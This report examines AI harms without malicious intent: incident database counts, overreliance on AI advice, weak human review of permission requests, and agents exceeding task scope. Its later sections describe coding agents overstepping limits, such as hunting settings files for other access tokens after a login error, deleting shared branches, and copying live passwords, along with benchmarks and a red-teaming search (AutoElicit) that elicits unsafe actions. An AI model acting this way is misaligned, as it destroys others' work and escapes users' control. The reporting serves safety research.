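Hoffmann checked the six mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents, some of which involved more than one mechanism. AI failures contributed to 89 incidents. Another 48 were either harm by design or misuse, but it was unclear from the reports whether someone had built a harmful system or abused an ordinary one. Most of the incidents came from the unintentional mechanisms.

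That majority depends partly on Hoffmann's assumption that harm was unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum that runs through negligence and reckless disregard of obvious dangers, and the unintentional side includes harm caused by careless and even reckless deployers. The term "AI failures" also covers biased output, which DeepMind's researchers would often call misalignment.

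### What "intentional" means in the MIT repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks compiled from published frameworks, labels a risk intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it is unexpected, and "other" if the intent is unclear. It separately labels the main cause as a human, an AI or something else. Simon Mylius automatically applied this scheme to incidents in the AI Incident Database, which displays the results for 988 of them. Of these, 560 are labelled unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 other.

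On a literal reading, the "intentional" label covers harms that are expected but that nobody wants, such as the errors a hospital causes by using a tool with a known error rate. The counts also suggest that the label measures something other than human malice. Only 281 of the 988 incidents have a human as the main cause and 8 have neither a human nor an AI, so at least 127 of the intentional ones must have an AI as the main cause. Some of these may be frauds in which the classifier listed the tool as the cause instead of the fraudster.

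MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers a larger set of incidents from the same database, puts the share of intentional incidents at 51 per cent. Malicious actors account for 35 per cent of all its incidents but 57 per cent of those from 2025. According to MIT, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while fraud and scams grew. A surge in deepfakes would lower the share of capability and robustness failures even if their number stayed the same, so the fall does not necessarily mean that systems are failing less often.

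### Nine thousand incidents and what companies disclose

The much larger study *Whose Risks Count?*, from November 2026, combined all three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents since 2016. About two-thirds came from the OECD's monitor. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled every incident, and its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100.

One label comes close to showing whether a user was malicious. An incident is "within purpose" if someone used the system for its evident purpose, even if the system's errors, bias or design caused the harm. It is "misuse" if the use did not fit that purpose. But the label is based on the system's purpose rather than the user's motive, following the AI Act, so making a fake nude picture with an app sold for doing so counts as "within purpose". The paper gives no totals for this label.

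The study gives totals by type of risk, and "malicious actors and misuse" covers 3,828 incidents, or 43 per cent. The remaining incidents include some attacks. In April 2026, for example, hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into handing over Instagram accounts, which the study classifies under security vulnerabilities. Other incidents fit the description of harm without misuse or misalignment much better. In 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital.

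The malicious or intentional share is therefore 40 per cent in Li and colleagues' sample, 43 per cent here, and 42 or 51 per cent under MIT's scheme. The studies draw on overlapping databases and define their terms differently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the figures suggest that roughly half of recorded incidents, perhaps somewhat more, involve no obvious intention to harm. The share that also involves no misbehaving model is smaller by an unknown amount.

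*Whose Risks Count?* mainly compares incidents with what companies tell investors. Companies listed in the United States have to describe their important risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers found filings made before and after the event by a company involved, and checked whether either named the same type of risk as the incident.

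The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 per cent of system failures, a category that includes errors, false information and attacks on AI systems. They covered it for 2 per cent of harms to social systems, such as damage to the supply of reliable news or the concentration of power. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, but Google's parent company named no such risk in its filings before or afterwards.

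The researchers suggest that a harm tends to reach the filings once someone can make the company pay for it, and harm to the public rarely gives any one person a claim. They did not observe the costs directly, so this is an inference. The 67 per cent figure is generous, because a filing only had to name the type of risk to count. For example, Microsoft's statement that AI algorithms "may be flawed" counted as covering false statements that its Bing chatbot made up. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the matched incidents.

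Companies also vary in how much they disclose about overreliance, where people trust a system too much. Tesla warns investors about its driver-assistance features, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely do not disclose this kind of risk from their chatbots.

### What the counts leave out

Incident databases depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. Hoffmann expects them to contain too many attention-grabbing cases and too few of the less spectacular integration harms. Li and colleagues suspect that the press over-reports deepfakes and that people who use AI at work without permission hide it.

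This bias probably affects harms without a malicious user more than malicious ones. Someone who finds her face in a faked video knows she is a victim, but a patient whose doctor and scan-reading tool both missed a tumour may never learn that the hospital used a tool. Developers and deployers can collect much fuller data on their own systems, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have little incentive to share some of what they find. For most kinds of harm, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* therefore treats even a database that overcounts some incidents as a reasonable lower bound.

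The databases also miss slow harms, because they record events and some damage has no specific date. If students gradually learn less because they rely on chatbots, for example, no single essay can be recorded as the incident.

A count of incidents also can't show the rate of harm unless we know how often people use the systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared an index of incidents with an index of usage and found that usage was growing substantially faster, which would mean that incidents per use were falling. However, the comparison has only three annual data points, and its incident index mixes actual harm with thwarted attempts and unproven claims in lawsuits.

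Near misses are the largest gap in incident records for anyone studying honest failure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident to include events that could have caused harm, and the AI Incident Database also accepts near harms. But a lawyer who spots an invented case before filing has no reason to tell a journalist, and neither does an engineer who restores a deleted folder from a backup. Without those cases, the databases can't be used to measure how often human checks succeed.

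## Misplaced trust in AI advice and in human review

Experiments can measure how often people catch an AI system's errors because researchers plant the errors. Some experiments study people who act on a system's advice, such as doctors and patients. Others study people whose job is to check a system's actions before they take effect.

### Overreliance and well-calibrated trust

Researchers call it overreliance when people trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The usual starting point is *Humans and Automation* (1997), in which Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) paraphrases their "misuse" as over-trust. Misuse in this sense involves no malicious intent.

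Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny, is one cause of overreliance. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two types of error. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described the bias in aviation. The review considers it plausible that chatbots worsen the bias, because fluent prose can convey more confidence than the answer deserves, but it found no direct test of this.

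A person's trust in a system is well calibrated if they rely on it about as much as its accuracy justifies in each kind of case. An invented example shows why this is hard. A clinic has 1,000 X-rays to check for fractures. Its doctors, working alone, would read 850 of them correctly. A new tool reads 950 correctly, and the doctors would have read 40 of the other 50 correctly without it. With the tool, they accept all of its correct answers and four in five of its wrong ones.

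| | Errors by doctors alone | Errors by doctors with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 950 X-rays that the tool reads correctly | 140 | 0 |
| 50 X-rays that the tool reads wrongly | 10 | 42 |
| All 1,000 X-rays | 150 | 42 |

Errors fall by almost three-quarters, so the clinic was right to buy the tool. It leaves 140 patients better off, but 32 of the remaining 42 errors are new and affect patients whose X-rays the doctors would have read correctly without it.

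The doctors could do better still if they knew which kinds of X-ray the tool often misreads. Suppose 30 of its 50 errors occur among 100 X-rays of children. The tool is then right for 70 per cent of the children and almost 98 per cent of the adults. If the doctors are right 85 per cent of the time with both groups, following the tool for adults and their own judgement for children would leave about 35 errors. A doctor who knows only that the tool is 95 per cent accurate has no reason to treat the two groups differently.

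### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

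Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those given faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with faulty advice.

These averages seem to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors, so the damage in those three was probably greater. Because the trial had no group of doctors working without ChatGPT, it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group. The course may have helped, but it did not fully protect the doctors from faulty advice.

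*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when they were shown wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 per cent when the suggestions were correct to 19.8 per cent when they were wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

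The product was fictitious, and a hospital would probably not buy a tool that gets 30 per cent of mammograms wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how far specialists will follow bad advice once they trust its source, but not of how often they do so in hospitals.

Bad advice may also harm performance more than good advice improves it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an experiment in which nurses rated how concerned they were about intensive care patients. Compared with working without AI, the nurses did 53 to 67 per cent better when its predictions were most correct and 96 to 120 per cent worse when its predictions were most misleading.

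Other research finds that doctors trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two partly overlapped.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because someone can undervalue a tool's advice and still stop looking for themselves. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people responded too weakly to AI predictions but also made less effort when the AI was confident. In both the mammogram experiment and Agarwal's work with radiologists, people had trouble telling which predictions to trust, and asking them to trust AI more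 in general, or less, would not fix that.

Evidence from working clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that looked for signs that doctors had copied the assessments of a chatbot called PreA. A classifier trained to distinguish notes by doctors who had PreA's help from notes by doctors who did not did barely better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans also did not differ significantly between the two groups. Wholesale copying would probably have produced detectable differences. The result does not show how the doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment, which the experiments with planted errors measure.

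### The public and medical chatbots

Most patients lack the medical training to check a chatbot's answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested how well 1,298 British adults judged medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, including one in which a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a course of action, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home. Most people in the last group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

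When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models on average named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2 per cent. Participants without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and were significantly better at naming a relevant condition.

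Part of the loss occurred because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of what was necessary. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent, and participants then often failed to pick it out. A model typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of all suggestions were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

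The models were inconsistent too. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Only some of this is overreliance. Many participants did not use a correct suggestion, which is closer to what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. Trust would be more seriously misplaced if a health service saw a model's exam results and assumed that patients would benefit. Bean and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on medical exam questions was largely unrelated to how well people did when using it. Tests in which a second model played the patient were not much better at predicting this.

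Bean and colleagues ran the experiment between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users will benefit. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, could plausibly recover much of what participants left out, but it would still have to make clear which of its suggestions mattered most.

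### Invented citations

Court rulings provide an unusually good record of people acting on false AI output, because the filings are public and opponents have a strong reason to check them. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the researcher Damien Charlotin, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported a total of 2,334 on 23 November 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

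The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Lawyers suing an airline over a client's injury used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and found that they had acted in bad faith once the problem came to light, so only their original filing is an example of honest overreliance.

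The quarterly number of cases appears to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better AI models and tools. However, his total grew by 879 between 17 May and 23 November, more than the quarterly figures imply, so some cases must reach the list late and the counts for the most recent quarters may still rise.

Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are many cases, "all things considered". Courts handle an enormous number of filings, so he has a fair point about invented citations. His point is less reassuring about legal errors in general, because the database contains only the cases that courts noticed and wrote about.

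According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes make mistakes that are harder to spot. They rely on a decision that a higher court has set aside, concede a point that the client did not need to give up, or cite a real case for something it does not support. Anyone can check whether a case exists, but a needless concession looks like ordinary legal writing. If better models replace invented cases with these subtler errors, the number of recorded incidents will fall faster than the number of clients who lose out.

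Researchers also cite references that language models made up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them, so many of these papers had already passed a check by someone other than the author.

### People as the safeguard

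Organisations often respond to the risk of AI errors by having a person approve the output, and some laws require this. A researcher who studies teachers' use of AI says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether this approval works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

Coding agents make the question easy to test, because many of them ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it had no effect, since only the text was different.)

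The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent of those that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

These figures warrant caution. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may instead have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline over time compares different people, and those who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth request. Anthropic also published the results to justify a change to its own product, replacing most permission requests with an automated check.

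Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This is weak evidence that they review carelessly, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. Stronger evidence is that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People may reject a plan as a matter of taste, but the contrast suggests that they think harder about an occasional large decision than about hundreds of small ones. At some point, 62 per cent of users have avoided permission requests by using a mode that skips them or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

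People can miss faults in an AI's work even when they pay attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in others, and in the rest had a "silent" defect that those checks did not catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

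Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. One recalled checking a system's work at first and then deciding to stop: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake. Checking less was often a sensible use of time, but some users did not notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

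People can also abandon correct judgements. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a simulation of drone warfare in which participants classified images as showing civilians or enemy fighters and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants' first assessments were mostly accurate, but they reversed them in most of the cases where the robot disagreed. They had seen pictures of children and of the devastation a strike causes, and the researchers believe they took the task seriously. The participants always made the final decision, and would presumably have taken the blame as well.

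### Loss of skill

A person who checks a system's work needs to know how to do that work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation tends to leave people supervising a process while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when it fails.

The best-known medical example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. It compared only examinations that doctors carried out without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

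If the AI caused this fall, it harmed patients who were examined without it. But the study was observational, so other changes at the centres or differences between the patients could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn. The doctors may instead have got used to the AI pointing out growths, and searched less actively when it was off. That would matter just as much to a patient, but it should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

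Evidence from other professions is thinner. One interviewee in Dissanayake and colleagues' study felt that their coding was getting rusty because AI now generated everything, but this is one person's impression. *Looks Fine to Me* studied single sessions, so it can't show whether people who rely on agents for years get worse at finding silent defects.

In the X-ray example, a loss of skill would be hard to notice. If the doctors' unaided accuracy fell from 85 to 75 per cent, the clinic would still see few errors, because the tool reads most X-rays correctly. The decline would show when the tool was unavailable or wrong. The clinic would also lose its way of measuring the tool's accuracy, since it judges the tool's answers against its doctors' answers.

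### Explanations, warnings and forced pauses

Having AI systems explain their advice has done little to help people tell good advice from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on correct and incorrect answers alike. Annotating the predictions given to the intensive care nurses made no significant difference.

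Explanations can help if they make an answer easy to check. In five studies with 731 participants, reviewed in *AI Watchdog* (2026), they reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A route through a maze is easy to check because following it takes much less time than finding it, but a doctor who wants to verify the reasoning behind a diagnosis may have to go through the whole case again.

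This also helps explain why sources are more useful than reasoning. In the experiment with explanations, people were less likely to accept wrong answers that came with source citations. Hicks's article, published by the non-profit Free Law Project, recommends the group's free tool for finding the case a legal citation refers to. The tool makes invented cases very easy to catch, but someone still has to read a real case to see whether it supports the argument, which takes much longer.

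Warnings about AI errors have a limited effect. According to Scientific American, Boston University researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The students then checked its summaries significantly more often, but not its maths. Some said they had trusted its maths from the start, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* similarly concludes, from a trial with 400 people that included a permanent disclaimer, that warnings raise awareness more readily than they change behaviour.

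A stronger approach is to interrupt people with cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make users think before they accept an answer. For instance, users may have to commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. These features come from medicine and aviation, where checklists do a similar job. *AI Watchdog* concludes that, in one-off decisions, they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But the most effective versions were often the ones people found most frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), and companies that sell software have little incentive to frustrate their customers.

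Forcing functions also fail in some settings. Three of them did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations in a study where 373 participants assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They worked least well for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. Extra friction can also make people rely less on all advice, including good advice.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests milder friction, such as an extra click at a critical moment. Permission requests in a coding agent are friction of this kind, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved the requests without pausing. Interruptions probably have to be rare to work, or users will learn to dismiss them.

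Another possibility is that people lack a reason to check. Researchers at the Wharton School gave participants feedback on each answer and paid them for correct ones. Both measures reduced deference to a faulty AI, but neither eliminated it. Few jobs can offer such feedback or payments. A doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right, and someone who approves a harmless command learns nothing about how they would have handled a dangerous one.

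The most promising remedies change what reviewers are shown. Reviewers noticed faults that made an automatic check fail, so better checks would help them notice some defects they now miss. They also seem to give more thought to plans than to single commands, which is a reason to ask them fewer, larger questions. Neither remedy helps with an error that no automatic check can detect and that looks reasonable in a plan.

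### Whether better models solve the problem

Some overreliance disappears when a system improves. Trust that was excessive in a tool with 50 errors per 1,000 cases may be well placed in a tool with five. The fall in invented citations, if it is real, is due more to better models than to more careful lawyers. On this view, researchers who plant errors in half of a chatbot's recommendations are testing people on a much worse system than those people will use.

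The main objection is that rarer errors are harder to catch. Operators of highly reliable machines monitor them less as failures become less common, a pattern that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) traces through decades of research on automation. Even people who are trying to pay attention miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Holmes, Martin and Trueblood (2026) describe this effect in workers who label data for AI systems, who may be looking for fraud or signs of disease. Similarly, people watching videos of roads missed hazards more than twice as often when 4 per cent of the videos contained one as when half did.

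A better tool can therefore lead to worse results if reviewers relax so much that more errors get through. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, so ten get through. Its successor makes only 20 errors, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch only 30 per cent, so 14 get through. If the next version makes five errors, at most five can get through, even if the reviewers catch none. Improvement is most likely to make results worse at intermediate levels of accuracy, when the tool is good enough for reviewers to relax but still makes enough mistakes to need them.

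*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. This is one experiment on an unusual task, and it predates the current generation of models, so it can't establish how common the effect is.

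Employers could in principle pay people to stay alert. According to research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to secure consistent checking rises sharply as errors become rarer, because people have to keep making an effort to review output that is almost always correct. An organisation may then rationally choose to go without human review and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff engaged.

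Dropping the review makes sense if each error is minor and reversible. A rare wrong suggestion in a spelling checker does not justify a full-time reviewer. For a system that can delete a company's only backup or set the dose of a dangerous drug, even five errors per 1,000 may be too many, and a tired reviewer is least likely to stop these errors. Restricting what such a system can do is safer than depending on someone to notice an error in time.

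## Unclear limits on what an AI agent may do

When people give an agent a goal, they usually also have limits in mind, such as files it should leave alone. The scope of a task is the set of actions and targets the user has authorised. An agent can reach the goal and still do damage by going outside a scope that nobody described to it.

An instruction is underspecified if it leaves out limits or details that the person giving it takes for granted. Some underspecification is unavoidable. Jones and colleagues point out that a complete instruction would have to list every rule and expectation that bears on the task, and that ordinary language is appealing because nobody has to do this. Short requests work between people because the listener can fill in the rest. A guest who offers to clear the table knows not to throw away the plates. An agent learns many such conventions in training, but it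 often lacks the local knowledge a colleague would have, such as which messy folder holds the only copy of something.

### From "clean up old branches" to lost work

Programming teams keep their code in a shared store called a repository, where each line of work has its own branch. Programmers usually have local copies of some branches on their own computers, while the team's remote copies are on a server. Deleting a local branch affects one person, but deleting a remote branch removes it for the whole team.

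Anthropic describes a case, adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent had to fill several gaps in the request:

1. It had to choose an action. Cleaning up could mean deleting branches, archiving them or drawing up a list for the user to review. The agent chose deletion.
2. It had to choose a place. The user may have meant only the local branches, but the agent listed the remote ones.
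3. It had to decide which branches were old. It selected them with a pattern, which may not distinguish an abandoned branch from one whose owner is on holiday.
4. It issued a command to delete the branches that matched.

If one of those branches held the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work, that work would be lost. The user might not notice, because the old branches would be gone as requested.

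Small doubts also add up. If each of the first three choices independently has a 90 per cent chance of matching what the user wanted, the chance that all three match is 73 per cent.

Other everyday requests have the same problem. OpenAI warns that instructions such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can conceal commands that destroy data.

### Overeager behaviour and mistakes about reach

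Anthropic distinguishes overeager agents from agents that make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, and two more examples from its log illustrate the difference.

In one case, an agent got a login error partway through a task. Without asking, it searched settings files for other access tokens, which are strings of characters that work like passwords for software. This fits the description of overeager behaviour, because the agent treated its lack of access as a problem to solve.

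In the other case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a group of shared computers. The agent looked through the jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. The user had authorised the agent to cancel their own job, but the one it chose could have belonged to someone else.

Researchers disagree about whether overreach counts as misbehaviour, but the distinction helps with prevention either way. Knowing who owned the job would have prevented the second error. The agent looking for tokens needed a limit on what it could do about a failed login.

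### What happens when limits go unstated

Qu and colleagues tested whether agents overreach less often when told what the user has consented to. They wrote 76 tasks in two versions that were identical except for a short block of text stating that consent. With the block, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overreached in none of the tasks. Without it, the agent overreached in 13 of them, or 17.1 per cent. Removing the block also raised the rate from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9 to 21.1 per cent with MiniMax-M2.7.

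Qu and colleagues regard this mainly as a warning about test design. If a prompt states the limits, the agent only has to compare its actions with the text, so the test no longer measures whether it can work out limits for itself. The result is still encouraging for users, because a few extra words prevented most of the overreach.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers picked the 76 tasks by hand, and one combination of agent and model overreached in 21.1 per cent of runs in one trial but 6.6 per cent in another. In a larger set of 500 tasks, they randomly varied several features, including the wording and the number of distracting files. The effect of stating the limits shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points for Claude Code with GLM-4.6. Stating the limits probably helps most in tasks where agents are especially likely to overreach.

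*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which missing details matter most. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks from the daily work of running software, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task has one correct, safe action and 32 versions of its instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differ only in how clearly they describe the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared system. Five combinations of agent and model carried out the tasks with nobody approving their commands.

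The agents overstepped in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs, depending on the combination. They took no action in many runs, and overstepped in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they did act. The next table shows how often an agent that acted did the right thing and nothing more.

| What the researchers varied | Safe result at the clearest or least risky level | Safe result at the vaguest or most risky level |
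|---|---|---|
| How precisely the instruction identified the target | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| How clearly it described the action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| How far a mistake would spread | 42.4% | 43.0% |

The 8.6 per cent figure is partly a result of the test's design, so it is less alarming than it looks. At the vaguest level, phrases such as "the old one" fit several objects, so an agent that acts can succeed only by guessing correctly. A more revealing measure is how much less often the agents acted when the target was vague. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code acted in 65.3 per cent of runs when the target was clear and 36.4 per cent when it was vaguest. DeepSeek-v4 in an agent called OpenCode hardly changed, from 82.9 to 81.3 per cent.

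The risk of serious damage barely affected whether agents acted. Across all combinations, they acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0 per cent when it would spread to a shared system. Ji and colleagues tested only two levels of possible damage, so a starker warning might have had more effect. Still, a careful human operator would probably slow down before changing something other people depend on.

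Overstepping also depended on what the agents were working on. They exceeded the necessary scope in 14 to 38 per cent of runs on tasks with a self-contained target, such as a branch or an old file. This rose to 60 per cent when they controlled software releases and traffic, and 77 per cent when they managed infrastructure and monitoring. In these last two kinds of task, changing one item often involves settings that also govern many others.

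### Searching for failures

AutoElicit, the method Jones and colleagues developed, searches for a harmless instruction that will make an agent do something unsafe. Starting from an ordinary computer task, a language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur and rewords the task slightly to make that harm more likely. The agent carries out the reworded task, and another model examines what the agent did. If nothing unsafe happened, AutoElicit uses the result to reword the task again, up to ten times. It also checks that each version still sounds like a realistic request and does not ask for the harm.

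With Claude Haiku 4.5, released in 2025, this search succeeded for 72.5 per cent of 109 starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8 per cent of those in multi-application tasks. The agent had done nothing unsafe in five runs of each original task. In later trials on operating-system tasks, the search succeeded for 81.6 per cent of starting points with OpenAI's Operator and 85.0 per cent with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

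These figures measure how often a repeated search finds a failure, not how often an ordinary request goes wrong. The search continues until it finds a failure or runs out of attempts. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of doing something unsafe on each attempt. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 65 per cent, even if rewording the request has no effect. In AutoElicit, rewording did help elicit failures, and most of the successful searches needed at least one round of it.

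The automated judging also inflated some of the results. In a test of Opus 4.5 on 30 especially severe operating-system cases, the automatic evaluator reported success in 93.3 per cent, while human reviewers confirmed it in 56.7 per cent. The weaknesses did appear in other models, however. Jones and colleagues gave seven other agents 117 human-verified instructions, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35.0 and 53.8 per cent of the instructions led to unsafe behaviour at least once.

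*SNARE* also looks for failures, but across 24 kinds of overreach. It tries each kind a minimum number of times, then gives extra runs to those that have produced overreach most often. It also adds small nudges to the prompts or files. In one task, the user asked the agents only to move a database to a new format. All four agents shown copied live passwords into a file instead of referring to them by name, as a careful programmer would have.

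The overall rate was 19.51 per cent, but rates differed widely between combinations of agent product and model. Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex overreached in 4.8 per cent of runs, and OpenHands with GLM-5 in 57.2 per cent. OpenHands had the highest average of the four agent products, at 36.2 per cent. However, it had the lowest rates in the earlier benchmark by Qu and colleagues, where it asked before continuing. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 1.1 per cent in that benchmark and 42.8 per cent in *SNARE*.

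This may be because *SNARE* counts every file that an agent adds or deletes without being asked, including changes the user would have accepted. It also focuses on tasks that have already caused trouble. Whatever the reason, a ranking of agents from either benchmark is a poor basis for choosing a safe product.

### Ordinary use and newer models

Developers' own figures for routine work are far lower. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found destructive behaviour at a rate of 0.019 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003 per cent for GPT-5.5 in an internal simulation. *SNARE*'s average is about a thousand times higher than the GPT-5.6 Sol rate, but it measures something different, because every task in the benchmark contains a tempting way to overreach and minor changes count as well as destructive ones. A low rate can still mean many accidents when a product is popular.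 If the GPT-5.6 Sol rate applied to each task, a million tasks would include about 190 destructive ones.

Overreach does not necessarily decline with each release. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though the rates remained low. Vaughan quotes the company as saying that Sol read instructions too permissively, assuming it could do anything the user had not clearly prohibited.

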